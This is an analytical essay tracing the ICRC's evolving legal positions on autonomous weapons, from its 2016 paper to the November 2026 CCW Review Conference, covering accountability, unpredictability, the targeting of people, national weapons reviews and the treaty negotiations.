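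This answer is still incomplete. Suppose a commander trusts the official test results and activates a weapon in an area that seems empty of civilians, where it destroys a van with a family inside. The commander did not knowingly accept the risk, and the programmer had never heard of the place, so no one is guilty of a crime even though a human decided to deploy the weapon. The ICRC assumed what it needed to show when it made its conclusion depend on a person "to whom responsibility could be attributed". The State may owe the family compensation, but this punishes no one, and Gaeta expected State responsibility to deter violations only if States applied it faithfully.

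Ordinary weapons also cause accidents for which no one is to blame, but an autonomous weapon can do so while working exactly as designed, if a van happens to match its target profile. The ICRC seems to have known that the problem was unsolved. In its background paper for Versoix, it wrote that it is "unclear" how to attribute responsibility for unpredictable operations, but this sentence is not in the April paper. In 2025, the ICRC left accountability outside the scope of its position paper.

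### The firmer position of 2025

In 2016 the ICRC described unpredictability as a risk, but in 2025 it called it a reason why some weapons are already unlawful. It argued that if users cannot understand, predict or explain a weapon's output, using the weapon is "tantamount to blind firing". It considered such a weapon indiscriminate by nature because users cannot aim it at a specific military objective or limit its effects. The ICRC was referring to systems that work in opaque ways, especially those that keep learning after an attack has begun. It thought complex swarms based on machine learning would "likely" be unlawful as well.

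A weapon that passes this test may still be unlawful to use in a particular place. For example, a commander must not activate a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to set it off. The ICRC expects users to know how the sensors work, what fits the target profile, and how darkness, bad weather or enemy deception might affect the weapon.

The requirement to explain the output is the most debatable part of the ICRC's 2025 test. In 2019, the ICRC wrote that the neural networks used for image recognition are neither predictable nor explainable. Taken literally, the test would therefore rule out nearly all weapons that use such networks to choose targets, however well they performed in trials. Defenders of these weapons could reply that an artillery officer also works with probabilities, and that using a weapon with a known error rate is not the same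 as using it blindly. This is a fair point where conditions resemble the trials, but it is much weaker in war, because the enemy has every reason to make conditions different.

In the ICRC's view, each time a weapon selects and engages a particular person or object is a separate attack, and each attack begins when someone activates the weapon, not when the weapon strikes. This point had remained unclear at Versoix. The ICRC reasoned that people must make the legal judgements, and that they can only make them before the weapon starts to act without them. The CCW's rules on mines offer some support, since several apply from the moment someone lays the mine. The ICRC acknowledged that others disagree about what counts as an attack.

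Before activating a weapon, the commander must therefore be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. This is feasible only with tight limits on targets, area and duration. This requirement also closes the loophole that worried Moyes, because a commander cannot excuse one unlawful strike by pointing to the rest. The commander may consider strikes together only when judging military advantage. For example, if loitering munitions attack several radars as part of an assault on an air-defence system, the commander may judge the military advantage of each strike in light of the whole assault.

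Human control before a weapon operates can be enough, but only if people restrict the weapon so tightly that little can go wrong afterwards. They must also keep the ability to intervene as far as is feasible. A built-in feature such as automatic deactivation does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions, and commanders may have to choose a different weapon if doing so would spare civilians.

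In 2016 the ICRC said that machines "can and do effectively take decisions" that people have delegated to them, but in 2025 it said that the decision to carry out an attack "is always made by a human". The newer wording makes it harder for commanders to blame the machine. But the 2025 paper also said that users do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike. The human therefore decides to attack whatever fits the profile, which is a less specific decision than the wording suggests. The new wording is also hard to reconcile with the ICRC's 2016 ethical objection to machines making life-and-death decisions, because if people always decide, machines never make such decisions. The ICRC is still worried about control. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities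 "beyond the limits of human control".

### Why the ICRC opposes targeting people

In 2016 the ICRC only raised questions about human targets. By 2025 it found it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of breaking IHL. Its main reason is that a person's intent can affect whether it is lawful to attack them. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them keeps their protection from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it while doing so. The sensors might record the same movements in both cases.

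Soldiers can also become protected from attack within seconds, by surrendering or being wounded. States have no single agreed sign of surrender. Some take a white flag to mean surrender, while others take it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it, and a wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy to get help. An army that used large numbers of weapons unable to recognise such people might also violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

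Better AI could weaken part of this argument, since a future weapon might recognize gestures more reliably than the ICRC expects. But the commander would still have to judge at activation whether it will be lawful to attack people whom nobody has yet identified. Keeping civilians out of the area would not solve this problem, because the soldiers there could still surrender or be wounded.

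## National legal reviews, international limits and what States chose

The ICRC ended its 2016 paper with the practical problem of how to set limits on autonomous weapons. The ICRC saw at least three approaches:

1. States could strengthen their national legal reviews of new weapons.
2. States could define "lethal autonomous weapon systems" as the weapons that are legally or ethically problematic, and then limit autonomy on that basis.
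3. States could work out how much human control IHL and ethics require, and derive the limits from that.

The ICRC preferred the third approach, pursued alongside the first. States disagreed about definitions but broadly agreed that people must keep control over the use of force, so human control gave them a starting point. Existing law also supports human control, since commanders need some control over a weapon to apply the rules on attacks, even without a definition of LAWS.

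The ICRC thought the second and third approaches "might lead to the same end point", because both would identify weapons that need regulation or prohibition. If States defined the problematic weapons as those that people cannot adequately control, they would identify much the same weapons under either approach. Both would include a machine that hunted for people across a city for a week. But the results can differ, because a definition sorts weapons by type while a control requirement covers how people use them. For example, C-RAM would probably not be on a list of problematic weapons, but a commander who left it running unattended beneath a busy flight path would be exercising little control over it.

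### How an Article 36 review works

The duty to review a weapon begins when a State starts to study it and continues through development and purchase. In outline, the reviewer asks:

1. Does a treaty ban or restrict this type of weapon, as one does for blinding lasers?
2. Is the weapon indiscriminate by nature, or does it cause unnecessary suffering?
3. Can the armed forces use it lawfully in the circumstances they expect?

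A reviewer can reject the weapon, approve it, or approve it with restrictions, such as a rule against using it in towns.

A rifle is fairly simple to review. The reviewer checks that the bullets are lawful, and the soldier decides whom to shoot. An autonomous weapon takes over part of the soldier's job, so the reviewer also has to consider the rules on targeting. The ICRC wrote that this would demand "a very high level of confidence" that the weapon can do that part in compliance with IHL. The reviewer must also foresee the weapon's effects, mainly through testing, which is harder the more freedom of action the weapon has.

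There were no standard methods for such tests in 2016, and States had not agreed how reliable or predictable a weapon must be, or how to test its resistance to hacking. If a weapon chooses no wrong targets in 300 trials that resemble real use, its testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. Without an agreed standard, one reviewer might think that good enough for a weapon that attacks warships in the open ocean, and another might not.

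### Are national reviews enough?

The ICRC acknowledged that few States carried out reviews, but still called them a "critical measure". Article 36, the campaign group named after the provision, was much less hopeful. In *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a briefing paper for the April 2016 meeting, it argued that reviews were an insufficient response for several reasons:

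- Fewer than thirty States were known to have a review process.
- Only States that were considering autonomous weapons would review them. They would not have to publish the results, and no international body would check their work.
- States apply different law. Some consider human rights law in their reviews, for example, and others do not.
- Review teams are usually small and consist largely of lawyers, who may not understand a complex technical system.
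- A review normally examines one weapon, so it is a poor way to judge a general shift in human control over force. Each approval could also make the next one easier.

The group added that there was little evidence that reviews had ever stopped a problematic weapon. This point is weak, because States keep most reviews secret and a rejected design would rarely come to light. The lack of a shared standard is a more serious problem. Two competent and honest reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the Harpy, because the law does not specify how large an area it may search or for how long.

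The ICRC largely agreed with Article 36. It had already said in 2015 that national reviews could not replace international limits, so Article 36 was really arguing against the States that offered reviews as an answer to LAWS. But the two organisations differed on tactics. Article 36 wanted the CCW to discuss reviews separately, for all weapons, because it feared that they would divert effort from an agreement on LAWS. The ICRC thought that work on reviews and work on international limits would help each other. An international rule would certainly help reviewers by giving them something definite to apply.

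In its 2025 position paper, the ICRC called robust reviews essential but "not a sufficient response on their own". It argued that a rigorous review should already lead a State to impose many of the limits the ICRC recommends. However, States disagree about which limits follow from existing law, and the ICRC does not believe existing law answers every ethical and humanitarian question.

The ICRC also said that States must review a weapon again if machine learning, or any other change, affects how it selects or engages targets. Reviewers can examine a software update made between missions, but they have no opportunity to review changes that a weapon learns during a mission. The requirement therefore comes close to ruling out weapons that keep learning during missions.

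### The 2016 mandate

The ICRC wanted the December Review Conference to focus future work on the limits on autonomy. The April meeting of experts agreed on a more procedural recommendation, that the conference consider setting up an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts, which any CCW party could join.

The United States thought it was premature to set up a formal group, according to *From killer robots to incendiary weapons*, an account of the September preparatory meeting by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Russia also urged caution and pointed out that LAWS had no standard definition. Neither State blocked the decision in December.

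The mandate is Decision 1 in the CCW's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). The parties established a group "related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", which was to meet for ten days in 2017 under Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, follow the April recommendations and report to the parties' next annual meeting. The decision doesn't mention human control or limits on autonomy, so the ICRC got a formal process without the focus it had asked for. The parties did take up the first of the ICRC's three approaches, and said they were determined to "urge and support" States that did not yet review new weapons.

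States planned a first session of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) for April 2017 if the money arrived by 1 March, or for August if it did not, and a second for 13–17 November. The earlier session did not take place because contributions went unpaid, and the GGE first met on 13 November 2017.

### The turn to binding rules

Two years later the CCW parties endorsed eleven guiding principles that the GGE had drawn up. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to LAWS, and people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles also stress legal reviews. They are close to the ICRC's reasoning in 2016 but do not rule out any particular weapon.

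The ICRC decided that States needed to go further. In May 2021 it called for new, legally binding rules and made three recommendations:

1. States should prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
2. States should prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.
3. States should restrict all other autonomous weapons. They should limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use (for example, to places without civilians), and require effective human supervision with the ability to intervene.

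The ICRC had in effect combined two of its 2016 approaches. Its prohibitions identify specific problematic weapons, as the second approach would, and its restrictions specify the human control required, as the third would.

On 5 October 2023 Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, jointly called on States to negotiate a treaty by 2026. The CCW parties were more cautious. In November 2023 they extended the GGE's work and gave it the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the CCW's *Final report* (2025). The elements could therefore end up in a treaty or in a non-binding document.

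Support for a treaty grew as the draft developed. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 States did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The later count comes from a project of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but the 42-country statement is an official CCW document.

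### What the ICRC wanted to add in 2026

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC called the GGE's draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty in 2027. It proposed two additions and was keen to keep several parts of the draft, including a ban on using LAWS whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires.

The first would ban LAWS that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording comes from the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. Besides its concerns about wounded and surrendering soldiers, the ICRC feared that police forces would adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire them.

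The second addition would restrict LAWS to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is a military objective wherever it goes, but a civilian bus is one only while it carries troops, and a weapon activated during that time might strike the bus after they get off. Earlier drafts by the GGE's chair had contained this restriction, and the ICRC wanted it restored.

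Spoljaric and Guterres repeated their appeal on 25 August. They described the November Review Conference as the "clearest path available" to negotiations.

The GGE adopted its report on 4 September without the ban the ICRC wanted on weapons that target people. According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the ICRC said in a later working paper that a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was also left out of the final text. In the ICRC's view, the GGE had done little more than confirm general principles of IHL.

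The report recommends practical measures. States should operate LAWS under a responsible human chain of command, set appropriate limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and make it possible to deactivate the weapons where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much. Much of this advice resembles the list of factors that the ICRC posed as questions in 2016.

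### The arguments for and against a treaty

Before the Review Conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol within a year. They argued in their working paper that States should settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating instead of repeating the same discussions. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, also called a binding instrument urgent. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," as quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

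In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding document, 日本時事新聞 reports, because States could apply it without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also said that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on LAWS. Russia has likewise argued that existing law is enough. In a 2024 submission to the UN, Japan similarly asked for "effective rules" instead of legally binding provisions, and stressed that every State with advanced technology should take part.

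The American argument about ratification has some merit. A CCW protocol enters into force only six months after twenty States have accepted it, and it binds only those that join. But the United States wanted until the end of 2029 to produce a first version of its non-binding document, two years after the seven States hoped to have a draft treaty. The claim that no one has shown a need for new limits is doubtful, since States disagree about what the existing law requires. A non-binding document could settle some of that disagreement, but a government could abandon it whenever it became inconvenient.

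Japan's concern, that a treaty without the main military powers would restrain its members but not their rivals, is harder to answer. The ICRC replies by pointing to earlier treaties. The number of mine victims fell greatly after the Mine Ban Treaty, even though some military powers stayed outside it. The pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers worked better still. Since armed forces already use autonomous weapons, the laser precedent now fits only the kinds that nobody has yet deployed widely, such as those that search for and attack people.

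### The Review Conference of November 2026

On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW parties to start negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The General Assembly decides by majority, but the Review Conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November needed consensus.

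By then the parties had three proposals for the GGE's next mandate. One came from Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee dealing with the subject. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Schialer's deadline was a year later than the one the seven States had proposed.

| | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
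| Seven States | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The conference went badly from the start. The parties could not agree on an agenda or on rules of procedure, and the talks on LAWS moved behind closed doors. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold follows the wording as it weakened:

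1. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
2. On Friday afternoon, a new draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand.
3. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
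4. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he relied partly on what delegates told him in the corridors. He blames Russia for the last two changes, but the conference's final document names no one. His broader account is still plausible, since CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from arms-producing countries, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

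Under the mandate adopted on 21 November, the GGE is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The instrument should specify the IHL principles and requirements that apply to LAWS and explain how to put them into practice. The GGE must also consider whether States need to codify or develop the law further. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

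This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, because the GGE will now draft an instrument and not just its elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though she conceded that it could be viewed positively or negatively. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and repeated its demand for a treaty. Any single State can still prevent the GGE from recommending a protocol, and the States that resisted one in November have shown no sign of changing their minds.

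The GGE will next meet on 1–5 March 2027. Løvold thinks States serious about a treaty should now pursue it elsewhere, as Canada and Norway did with landmines and cluster munitions. With 163 votes in New York, they have enough support, but they would have to accept that the United States and Russia would probably stay away.
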